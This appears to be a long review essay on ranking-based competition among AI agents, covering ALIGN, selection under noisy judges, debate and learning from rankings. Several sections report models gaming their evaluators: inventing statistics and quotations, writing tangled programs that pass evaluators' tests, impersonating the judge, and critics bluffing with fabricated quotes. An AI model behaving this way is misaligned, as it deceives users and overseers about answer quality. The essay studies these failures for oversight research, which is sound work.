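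If the agent had kept submitting the 7, the same noise would have reduced the average only to 6.75, so most of the damage comes from the agent's response to the noise. With these payoffs, the switch becomes worthwhile once the principal gets more than one comparison in six wrong. Agreement of 73 percent between annotators implies an error rate of at least 16 percent, which is close to that threshold.

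Competition also weakens when the principal can't examine every submission. With ten agents, a principal that examines every submission is guaranteed at least the best solution of the second-best agent. If it examines only three submissions chosen at random, Hajiaghayi and colleagues can guarantee only the best solution of the ninth-best agent.

### What ALIGN guarantees

Zhu and colleagues assume that the agents have similar abilities and that their utilities are not negatively correlated with the principal's. They also assume that an agent never submits an answer if another of its candidates would be better for both the agent and the principal.

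Theorem 1(a) shows that the principal can do at least as well with several agents as with a single agent that has the same total number of candidates. To see why, suppose a single agent with 30 travel plans would propose plan X, its favourite among those the traveller accepts. If three agents with the same interests share the 30 plans, one of them has plan X and will submit either X or another plan the traveller likes at least as much. The traveller can then choose this plan or a better one from another agent.

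Theorem 1(b) concerns how well the principal can do in equilibrium. It shows that there is an approximate equilibrium in which every agent submits the candidate the principal likes most. Here "approximate" means that an agent might still gain by switching, but by no more than

$$\varepsilon=2\left(1-e^{-N^2/(2(N-1)^2)}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of agents. For three agents, this tolerance is about 1.35. Utilities run from −1 to 1, so no switch could ever gain more than 2. An agent could therefore gain about two-thirds of the entire range by abandoning the principal's favourite, and the theorem would still count the situation as an approximate equilibrium. The tolerance falls to 0.92 with ten agents and never goes below 0.79.

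With three agents, the probability that every agent's best choice for itself is also the principal's favourite is at least 32 percent. The tolerance is large because the proof allows for the largest possible loss in the other 68 percent of cases. Hajiaghayi and colleagues had derived the 32 percent figure for unrelated interests, and Zhu and colleagues argue that positively related interests can only raise it. The theorem therefore gives agents little reason to stay with the principal's favourite, and it doesn't show that learning will lead them to this equilibrium.

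Theorem 2 shows that if an agent starts with equal probabilities on *K* candidates, its total regret after *T* rounds is at most ηT/4 + (ln K)/η, where η is the learning rate. If η is chosen to suit *T*, the average regret shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. With two candidates and the settings used in the experiments, however, the bound is still 0.37 per round.

Theorem 3 states that the agents' average probabilities approach a Nash equilibrium. With three agents and two candidates each, the 95 percent confidence bound on what an agent could gain by switching is still above 5 after 20 rounds. No agent can gain more than 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that point. Lowering the bound to 0.2 would take more than 11,000 rounds. Agents may learn much faster in practice, as in the example above, but the theorem doesn't ensure it.

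The printed proof of Theorem 3 also has a gap. It treats the agents' average total reward over the rounds as equal to the total they would get by drawing independently from their average probabilities. This is true if the rewards always add up to zero, as they do for ranks with evenly spaced rewards. But ALIGN multiplies each reward by the agent's confidence, so the total depends on what each agent submits, and low regret alone does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium.

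The guarantees concern the principal's utility, not whether answers are correct, and they assume that the ranking follows that utility. If the principal values polish, every theorem can hold while the agents submit polished wrong answers.

### When the principal can't see the value, or ranks for someone else

A ranking can differ from the principal's utility because the value of a submission is hard to check, as when the traveller can't inspect a hotel room in Lisbon from home. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a single agent that may misstate the value of its proposal, and a principal that can pay to check it. If checks are expensive, always checking the proposal can be much worse than choosing an option unchecked. If consulting the agent is free, the principal can get at least a third of the best achievable value by using the better of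 two policies. One is to ask for a single proposal and check it, and the other is to choose the option with the highest expected value unchecked.

When a model ranks on a user's behalf, an honest description of the user's wishes may not produce the best result. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) proves that an honest description is optimal only if it leads the model to take the best action for the user that any description could produce. For example, if a cautious judge model favours plans that cost 80 percent of the stated budget, a traveller who wants to spend €1,000 would do better to state a budget of €1,250.

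Dube capped the actions of language models from five providers and tested them. With every model, an honest report left some value unclaimed, and an inflated report recovered it. The theory covers delegated actions in general, and the tests don't measure how often people misdescribe what they want to a model that ranks. But the results suggest that a cautious judge can give users a reason to misstate what they want.

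### What the ALIGN experiments found

Zhu and colleagues tested ALIGN on three sets of mathematics problems: MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and GSM-Hard (a version of GSM8K with larger numbers). The three agents were Mistral 8B, Zephyr 7B and Phi-3 Mini. These are small, older models, so the results are mainly useful for comparing methods.

The baselines include self-consistency, which samples 16 answers and takes the most common one, and a simplified version of rStar, which uses a judge to check and score the agents' submissions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

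| Method | MATH | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with worked examples | 8.0 | 40.4 | 17.7 |
| Principal alone | 10.2 | 33.5 | 15.6 |
| Self-consistency | 13.2 | 62.8 | 24.1 |
| rStar | 33.0 | 57.1 | 22.8 |
| ALIGN | 34.8 | 64.3 | 24.6 |

ALIGN scores highest on all three, but it beats self-consistency by only 1.5 points on GSM8K and 0.5 on GSM-Hard. The GSM8K gap is roughly 20 of about 1,300 test questions. The sampling error on each score is about 1.3 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

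ALIGN also uses far more computation than self-consistency. On GSM8K, its three agents together made about 275 model calls per question to produce their candidates, while self-consistency used 16 samples. rStar is a closer comparison, because it also uses a judge to select among the agents' answers. ALIGN beats rStar by 1.8 points on MATH, 7.2 on GSM8K and 1.8 on GSM-Hard.

The agents' own scores help to show where the improvement comes from. Each cell gives an agent's accuracy before and after the competition:

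| Problem set | Mistral | Zephyr | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 30.4 → 32.6 | 28.8 → 29.4 | 29.6 → 30.6 |
| GSM8K | 56.8 → 57.4 | 60.2 → 60.1 | 55.8 → 56.4 |
| GSM-Hard | 23.4 → 23.7 | 19.3 → 19.5 | 23.9 → 24.4 |

On MATH, the agents were already about 30 percent accurate before the competition, so most of ALIGN's lead over self-consistency probably comes from the tree search. Learning from the ranking raised an agent's accuracy by at most 2.2 points, and Zephyr got slightly worse on GSM8K. ALIGN's final score on GSM8K is 4.2 points higher than its best agent's, which suggests that choosing among the submissions helped more than the agents' learning.

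These changes are much smaller than the rise from 50 to 88 percent in the worked example. The agents may often have had no correct candidate, or the principal may not have recognised one when they did. If the code followed the printed pseudocode, that would also explain why the agents learned so little.

Zhu and colleagues also ran ALIGN on MATH with three copies of Mistral 7B that differed only in how randomly they generated text. ALIGN scored 34.4 percent, compared with 33.0 for rStar. Each copy improved by 0.6 to 1.0 points. Agents can therefore gain a little even when they are all the same model, though ALIGN's final score was only 0.2 points above the best copy's.

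### Does it matter which model is the principal?

To test this, Zhu and colleagues replaced the principal, Qwen2.5 7B, with Llama 2 7B and used 300 questions from each set. They conclude that ALIGN is robust to the choice of principal because it again beat the other methods. But the final answers were less accurate than those of the best single agent before the competition:

| Llama 2 as principal | MATH | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
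|---|---|---|---|
| rStar | 26.8 | 50.0 | 28.1 |
| ALIGN | 29.1 | 60.3 | 29.4 |
| Best single agent, before competing | 31.4 | 60.7 | 30.3 |

With 300 questions, the sampling error on each score is close to 3 points, so these gaps could also be due to chance. A user would also need some questions with known answers to find out which agent was best. Still, the results don't show that a weak principal adds anything to a good agent. Two agents also got worse. Falcon 7B, which replaced Phi-3 on MATH, fell from 18.7 to 16.1 percent, and Zephyr fell from 22.2 to 21.9 percent on GSM-Hard.

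The second experiment also may not have tested a different principal. The paper names Qwen2.5 7B as the principal in the main experiments, but its implementation details list Llama 2 7B for the same role. If the implementation details are right, the principal was Llama 2 in both experiments. The "principal alone" scores are ambiguous too, because the paper describes them both as the principal working without agents and as the answers it selected in the final round.

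Zhu and colleagues also checked two of their assumptions. For 89 to 98 percent of problems, depending on the agent and the problem set, no alternative answer was better for both the agent and the principal. The agents' utilities correlated positively with the principal's on average, but sometimes weakly. For Phi-3 on GSM8K, the average correlation was 0.16, and it was positive for only 66 percent of problems. These checks compare the agents' utilities with the principal's, so they wouldn't reveal a bias that both share.

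None of the experiments varied the error in the ranking, for example by reversing some of the principal's verdicts or favouring longer answers. All the tasks were in mathematics, where a known answer can show whether the principal chose well. The results therefore do not show how agents would respond to a noisy or biased ranking of travel plans, letters or designs.

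## Does adding agents make up for a flawed ranking or exploit it?

In the ALIGN experiments, choosing among several submissions seemed to help more than the agents' learning did. A principal who makes random mistakes can gain a lot from having more submissions to choose from. The gain can disappear if a few of the mistakes are very large, or if the agents adapt their work to the principal's weaknesses.

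### How much does a wider choice help?

Suppose the quality of travel plans follows a standard normal distribution, so an average plan scores 0 and about two-thirds of plans score between −1 and 1. The traveller perceives each plan's quality plus an independent normal error with standard deviation *s*. If each of *N* agents submits one plan, the plan that the traveller ranks first has an expected quality of

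$$\frac{m(N)}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

Here *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is what a perfect principal would get.

Perceived quality has a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), so the winner's perceived quality averages *m*(*N*) × √(1 + s²). On average, only a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of this is true quality, because a lucky error usually helped the winning plan rank first. Multiplying the two gives the formula. The same assumptions give a pairwise accuracy of 1/2 + arctan(1/s)/π, which is 75 percent when *s* is 1.

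| Agents | No error | *s* = 0.5 (85% pairwise accuracy) | *s* = 1 (75%) | *s* = 2 (65%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 1.77 | 1.12 |

With *s* = 1, the traveller gets 71 percent of a perfect principal's gain, whether there are three agents or 100. Adding agents can make up the difference, but the number needed rises steeply. With six agents, this noisy traveller does slightly better than a perfect one with three. Matching a perfect choice from ten takes about 42 agents, and matching a perfect choice from 100 takes about 3,000.

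The traveller could instead judge the same three plans four times, with independent errors each time, and average the results. This would halve *s* and raise the winner's expected quality from 0.60 to 0.76. Ranking 12 plans once would raise it to 1.15, so adding agents helps more here, provided the traveller can rank 12 plans as carefully as three.

The formula also assumes that the agents' plans vary independently, but copies of one model tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses. If half of the variance in quality is shared by all the plans, ten agents yield 0.63 at *s* = 1, compared with 1.09 when the plans vary independently.

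### A few very large errors

These results depend on errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that the traveller ranks plans perfectly unless they contain an invented award or a similar false claim. One plan in 100 contains such a claim, which makes it look far better than any honest plan. If several plans do, the one with the most extravagant claim wins. False claims are equally common in good and bad plans, so a plan that wins this way is on average no better than one picked at random.

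Shown two plans at random, this traveller would still pick the better one 99 percent of the time. But a false claim is more likely to turn up as the number of agents grows:

| Agents | Chance that a false claim wins | Winner's quality, rare false claims | Winner's quality, normal error with *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.39 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.92 | 1.77 |
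| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 2.29 |

The gain peaks between 20 and 25 agents and then falls to zero. With 100 agents, a traveller who ranks 99 percent of pairs correctly gets a worse plan than one who ranks 75 percent correctly. Pairwise accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well a principal will choose from many outputs.

In general, selecting from more candidates can fail to improve the winner when error has heavier tails than quality, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulates this kind of selection with up to 65,536 candidates. With normally distributed errors, the winner's quality kept rising as the number of candidates grew. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, the winner's quality never rose significantly above average.

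Selection can also lower accuracy when the judge is a real model. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment sampled answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, score them. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 20, the judge scored the winning answers to programming problems higher, but fewer of them were correct. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

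Independent normal error can't explain the decline in programming, because under the formula more candidates always help. The judge probably gave some of its highest scores to wrong answers. The experiment used only 28 questions across three subjects, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Agents that work on appearance

In the examples so far, the agents don't respond to the principal's errors, but they may once rank becomes a reward. Rauba and colleagues give an example of a reward that works. A mine owner can't see how hard a miner works but can see how much gold the miner finds. Because the miner can't fake gold, a bonus for a good find makes hard work worthwhile, and the owner's expected profit rises from $1,000 to about $1,433.

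A travel plan is easier to fake. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) covers jobs with several parts, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Paying for the parts that are easier to measure can draw effort away from the rest.

Suppose an agent can divide ten units of effort between checking facts and polishing the text. Each unit of checking adds 1 point to how good the plan looks to the traveller, and each unit of polishing adds 1.1. The agent maximizes its chance of winning by spending all ten units on polishing, so overvaluing polish by 10 percent is enough to end fact-checking.

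Diminishing returns make the outcome less extreme. If the points from each activity grow with the square root of the effort, and polish earns twice as many points as checking for the same effort, the agent still spends two of its ten units on checking. If true quality grows with the square root of checking alone, it falls to 45 percent of what it would be with all ten units spent on checking.

Adding agents doesn't make up for a flawed ranking, because they all face the same incentive. For example, the three agents each wrote up to the page limit.

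Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and their workers respond strongly to incentives. The traveller could similarly book the top-ranked plan without rewarding the agents, so that they can't learn to exploit the ranking.

### Do models learn to convince people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models trained on human approval become more convincing without becoming more accurate. They used two small, now outdated models, one that answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs.

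The researchers trained the first model on scores from a reward model, which had learned from Chatbot Arena votes in one version and from people's judgments of answers to the same kind of question in the other. The programming model earned a reward if its program passed the problem's two simplest tests. This reward imitated how the evaluators checked programs.

The researchers then hired 35 people to evaluate the answers about stories and ten students to evaluate the programs. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions from before and after training, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved:

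| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments on the same task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented convincing statistics and quotations, and wrote tangled programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs after training than before, so they weren't taking less care. When models trained directly on correctness were wrong, they misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to have been the cause.

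Later work casts doubt on the size of the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code for the story task cut the stories short during training. The remaining text wasn't enough to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

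Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and full stories for both models. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed around 50 percent in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose.

The correction covers only one of the three setups and doesn't repeat the human evaluation. It also doesn't rerun the programming experiment, whose code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Its results suggest that training on approval can improve accuracy when the reward model can check answers against the source. A traveller who ranks hotels without seeing them is closer to the original setup.

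Newer evidence of exploitation comes from training against a judge model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each answer eight times, and the reward was the share of verdicts that accepted it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

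Accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The model learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems faulty and to write comments that appeared to come from the judge. By the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of its answers impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

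Kenton and colleagues also had the judge compare two solutions. The model learned to exploit these comparisons even faster than single verdicts, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This fits the earlier finding in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that distracting features sway comparisons more than scores.

### Can a second agent expose the errors?

Extra agents may be more useful if they criticise one another's work. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two agents argue and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. For example, if one agent recommends a hotel "five minutes from the beach", its rival could win by showing that the beach is an hour away, and the traveller judging the debate would need to check only the distance.

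Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single agent argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two judge models assessed claims about Covid and the climate more accurately with a correct consultant but much less accurately with an incorrect one. Debate was more robust, though its results varied with the order of the speakers and the strength of the models.

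Consultancy can also look worse than it needs to, because some experiments order the consultant to defend an answer it would not have chosen. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) let the agents argue for their own views. A proposer wrote and defended a solution, and in the debate version a critic running the same model agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

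The table shows how much debate improved the judge's verdicts over consultancy. The measure, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything doesn't get a high score.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change with debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
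| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two smallest changes could easily be due to chance, and the first figure in the table fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. Where debate helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This is useful for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the agent a mistake.

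In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken, tending to summarise the criticism instead. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both conditions before relying on debate. They can't fully separate these conditions from the models' general ability, because there were only five pairings and the successful ones were also the most capable. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics and concludes that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability.

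The benefit of debate also depends on what the judge can see. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's earlier successes, including those of Khan and colleagues in 2024, came mostly from reading tasks in which the debaters could quote a passage hidden from the judge. The benefit shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains in 2024 on mathematics, coding and logic problems, which the judge could see in full. Some of the early benefit therefore came from debaters supplying facts the judge lacked, which could still help a traveller who hasn't read the hotel's reviews.

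The newest evidence suggests that people and weaker models may respond differently to debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded human judges' answers before and after they read the arguments, so the result doesn't depend on how much they already knew. Their accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent with debate and went from 51 to 49 percent with consultancy.

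The debate group started about 10 points lower and had more room to improve, which makes the comparison less clear. Even after a debate, people were wrong more than 40 percent of the time. Accuracy on related topics rose from 51 to 58 percent, but this change could easily be due to chance. People who were very confident after a debate were more often right, so a principal could give more weight to confident verdicts.

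*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines how well debate works as models improve. One result is encouraging, since the overseer's performance improved with general ability while its opponent's stayed roughly constant. But as Elasky and colleagues point out, the success rate still fell as the supervised system grew stronger relative to its overseer, as it did in the study's other three games.

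### Does debate still help after training?

Debate that helps a judge at first may stop helping when the agents learn from the judge's verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training debaters helped, but on reading tasks where the debaters could see the text and the judge saw only the quotations they chose. Kenton and colleagues tested debate without this advantage by adding a critic to their mathematics experiment. The same model played both proposer and critic. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

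Peak accuracy was 72.6 percent without the critic, 74.7 percent with it, and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained the model on correct answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas without it accuracy fell. This is the more useful result, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. Debate also slowed training, partly because only half of each batch trained the proposer.

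The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising criticisms above a limit of 50 to 150 words, but such limits can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

Exploitation was worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy almost to the level of the standard judge with a single criticism. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from replies, possibly because their critics had not been trained to win and so were less likely to bluff.

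The two projects that studied the critic's training reached different conclusions about whether it matters. Arcadia Alignment found that adding an ordinary critic stopped the fall in accuracy on programming problems, and that choosing the most damaging of ten criticisms made almost no further difference. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, critics that didn't learn alongside the proposer were no better than having no critic. The results may differ because choosing from 20 answers puts much less pressure on the judge than a long training run, in which the proposer can learn tricks that were very rare at the start.

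Better critics may not be enough if the judge is poor. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic on correct answers to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this accurately. They rewarded another for convincing a weaker judge of the correct verdict, which was much harder, and it improved only slowly.

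## Can agents learn good joint behaviour from order alone?

Critics and better judges can make rankings more accurate, but even a perfect ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than another. Suppose a traveller is choosing one planning agent for all future trips. On city breaks, which make up 60 percent of the trips, agent A's plans are better than agent B's by 0.1. The other trips involve connecting flights, and B's plans are better by 1 on those. A ranks first on most trips, but B is better by an average of 0.34 per trip (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1).

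Suppose B's advantage on trips with connections is also only 0.1. A is then better by 0.02 on average, but the error-free rankings still put A first 60 percent of the time, so a learner can't distinguish the two situations however many rankings it sees. If it uses A for a share *x* of trips, it loses 0.34*x* per trip in the first situation and 0.02(1 − *x*) in the second. Using A about 6 percent of the time minimizes the worst-case loss, at 0.019 per trip in either situation, and this loss doesn't shrink over time. If A's advantage in the second situation could be 1 while B's stayed at 0.1, the worst-case loss would be at least 0.21 per trip for any choice of *x*.

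The missing sizes matter because the system has to make the same choice for both kinds of trip. If it could tell beforehand which kind of trip it had, it could use A for city breaks and B for connections, and the order alone would be enough.

Training a model involves similar compromises, because improving some answers can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 test examples while training a single model on pairwise comparisons. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27 percent of the examples rose. They prove that no algorithm using only comparisons can always pick the model its developer would most prefer, because correcting dangerous medical advice and polishing a sentence each count as one win.

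One proposed remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one reply with a better one. Researchers collected over 25,000 such judgments, which reportedly took 6 to 10 percent longer than plain comparisons. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56 percent less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, because the first model was trained on the same kind of data used in the test. The payments were also hypothetical. But annotators still compare two replies, so the method may avoid some of the problems of scoring each reply separately.

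### How randomness can reveal the size of a gap

A principal who sometimes errs can reveal more than one who never does, provided that errors are rarer when the gap is larger. At a temperature of 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives these chances that A comes first in the traveller's two situations:

- B wins by 1: 0.6 × 0.525 + 0.4 × 0.269 = 42.3 percent
- B wins by 0.1: 0.6 × 0.525 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 50.5 percent

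A learner that knows these are the only two possibilities can now tell them apart with about 98 percent accuracy after 600 rankings. Without that knowledge, it would need about 38,000 rankings to be reasonably confident that 50.5 percent is really above half.

This doesn't work in general, because the probability curve is S-shaped. A gap of 1 is ten times as large as a gap of 0.1, but it moves the probability only about nine times as far from 50 percent, so a rare, large win counts for too little. Suppose A wins by 0.1 in 90.6 percent of rounds and B wins by 1 in the rest. B is better by 0.0034 on average, but at a temperature of 1, A still comes first 50.09 percent of the time. The percentage would be the same if A were better by 0.0036 in every round, so more rankings can't remove the possible loss, though it is tiny at this temperature.

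The problem would disappear if the probability that A comes first rose in a straight line with the gap, for example as (1 + gap)/2, where the gap is A's score minus B's. A would then come first 33 percent of the time in the traveller's first situation and 51 percent in the second. The average gap would always equal (2 × the share of times A comes first) − 1, whatever mixture of large and small gaps produced it.

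*A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits* (Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot, 2015) shows that learning from comparisons alone is possible even if the options' values change arbitrarily. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. In a dueling bandit, it chooses two options at a time and learns only how they compare. The paper's algorithm, REX3, then becomes more likely to choose the winner and less likely to choose the loser. With two options and 10,000 rounds, its average regret, which is how far its reward per round falls short of the best single option's, is at most about 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, notes that this bound matches the original one for EXP3, a standard algorithm that receives numerical rewards.

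The proof requires the comparison to equal the difference in rewards. This is true if each plan either succeeds or fails and the principal reports a win, a tie or a loss. The requirement is much less plausible for a choice between two decent hotels.

Real errors may also be unrelated to the size of the gap in value between two options, in which case they carry no information about it. A careless user who answers at random, for example, is just as likely to misjudge a dangerous plan as a slightly dull one.

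### When can a learner achieve low regret?

In *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, Liu and colleagues ask when a learner that sees only rankings can bring its average regret towards zero. They allow utilities to change in any way over time and consider two kinds of principal. One ranks by utility in the current round, like a stream of customers who each rank once and leave. The other ranks by average utility so far, like a regular customer who remembers past visits.

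The feedback can also be full or partial. With full feedback, the principal ranks every available action in every round. With partial feedback, the principal ranks only the actions the learner proposes, and each action's average covers only the rounds in which the learner proposed it.

The table summarises the results for *T* rounds. "Impossible" means that for any learner, some sequence of utilities keeps regret high.

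| Ranking based on | Feedback | Low regret impossible | Low regret possible at a constant temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current round | Full or partial | Temperature of 0.1 or less | If utilities vary slowly |
| Average so far | Full | Temperature of order 1/(*T* log *T*) or less | Without further assumptions about utilities |
| Average so far | Partial | Temperature of order 1/log *T* or less | If total variation grows more slowly than *T*^(1/3) |

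Liu and colleagues measure variation by adding up the changes in utility from one round to the next. Utilities vary slowly if this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A traveller who changes priorities five times in 10,000 trips easily meets this condition. But if city breaks and trips with connections alternate at random, the gap between A and B changes by about 0.5 per round on average, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the condition fails.

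The proof for current-round rankings uses two worlds with a temperature of 0.1:

| World | A's advantage over B | Average advantage | A ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 in 4/13 of rounds, +0.15 in the rest | −0.05 | 56.8% |
| 2 | −0.02 in about 58% of rounds, +0.1 in the rest | +0.03 | 56.8% |

The environment chooses between the two advantages at random in each round, so the rankings have the same probabilities in both worlds. Any learner therefore chooses A equally often, on average, in both. If that share is *x*, the learner loses 0.05*x* per round in world 1 and 0.03(1 − *x*) in world 2. At least one of these losses is about 0.019 or more, so total regret in that world grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The printed proof covers only a temperature of 0.1, but the traveller's example gives the same result for error-free rankings.

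### Why a memory helps, and when it doesn't

A principal who remembered past trips would solve the traveller's problem by ranking A and B by their averages, which is the order the learner needs. After enough trips, B has the higher average if its wins are worth 1, and A has the higher average if B's wins are worth 0.1.

But a ranking of averages can hide a change even when it has no errors. Suppose A earns 1 point per round for a while, then B earns 1 per round for almost as long. A's average stays higher, so A still ranks first while B earns all the points. A learner that stays with A misses those points, but one that switches too early loses points if A's run continues. The proof combines runs of many lengths and shows that under some pattern the learner loses about 0.04 points per round over 1,000 rounds. This bound shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and is still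 about 0.02 over a million.

Under partial feedback, the learner may also fail to detect that A has improved if it has mostly stopped proposing A. A few good results won't move A's average above B's, and trying A often enough to find out would produce many worse results if B were still better.

These impossibility results apply to extremely consistent principals. When *T* is 1,000, the proofs require a temperature below about 0.00004 for full feedback and 0.002 for partial feedback. (The second figure uses a constant of 3/200, which the calculation needs; the proof gives 200/3, apparently a misprint.) People are unlikely to be this consistent, but a judge model that always returns the same verdict on the same pair might be, because it acts like a principal with a temperature of zero.

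### How the learning works

The algorithms of Liu and colleagues first estimate the hidden utilities. They take a window of recent rankings, count how often A beats a reference action, and convert that share *p* into a gap:

$$\text{estimated gap}=\tau\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The learner then gives the estimates to an ordinary algorithm that takes numerical rewards. A longer window reduces random error but includes older rankings, so utilities must change slowly. Averages do so automatically. If utilities lie between −1 and 1, then after *t* rounds, one more round can change an average by at most 2/*t*.

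The error bound for these estimates depends heavily on temperature. When the learner proposes every action, the bound contains the factor τ(e^(1/τ) + 1)²:

| Temperature | Factor in the error bound |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49 million |
| 0.5 | 35 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 10 | 44 |

The number of rankings needed for a given precision grows with the square of this factor, so a temperature of 0.5 requires over six times as many as a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, a gap of 1 causes a reversal only about once in 22,000 rankings, which makes the size of the gap very hard to estimate. Smaller gaps are easier to estimate because they cause more reversals. At the same temperature, a gap of 0.1 causes one 27 percent of the time.

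The algorithm also needs the temperature as an input. A constant error in the temperature scales every estimated gap by roughly the same factor, so the same action may still look best. But if some rounds come from careful annotators and others from careless ones, gaps in the careless rounds will look too small.

Even where learning is possible, the guarantees are weak. For full feedback on averages, the best settings the theorem allows give a total regret bound of order *T*^(5/6), ignoring logarithms. Halving the average regret bound then takes 64 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for standard algorithms with numerical rewards.

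### Is it easier if rewards are stable?

Maran, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Bandits with Ranking Feedback*, had already studied error-free rankings of averages, with the learner trying one option per round. The ranking reflects everything the learner has tried so far, whereas feedback in a dueling bandit compares only the two options just tried. They prove that low regret is impossible if rewards can change arbitrarily. Liu and colleagues extend this to principals who make occasional errors and to full feedback.

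When average rewards are stable, agents can learn good behaviour from order alone, but they lose more reward while learning than they would with numerical rewards. When two options swap places in the ranking, the learner can infer that they are close. But if the better option stays ahead from the start, the learner can't tell whether the gap is large or small. With numerical rewards, regret (the total reward lost) can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Maran and colleagues prove that learning from rankings can't achieve this rate, although their algorithm DREE comes arbitrarily close. DREE usually chooses the top-ranked option but occasionally tries the others.

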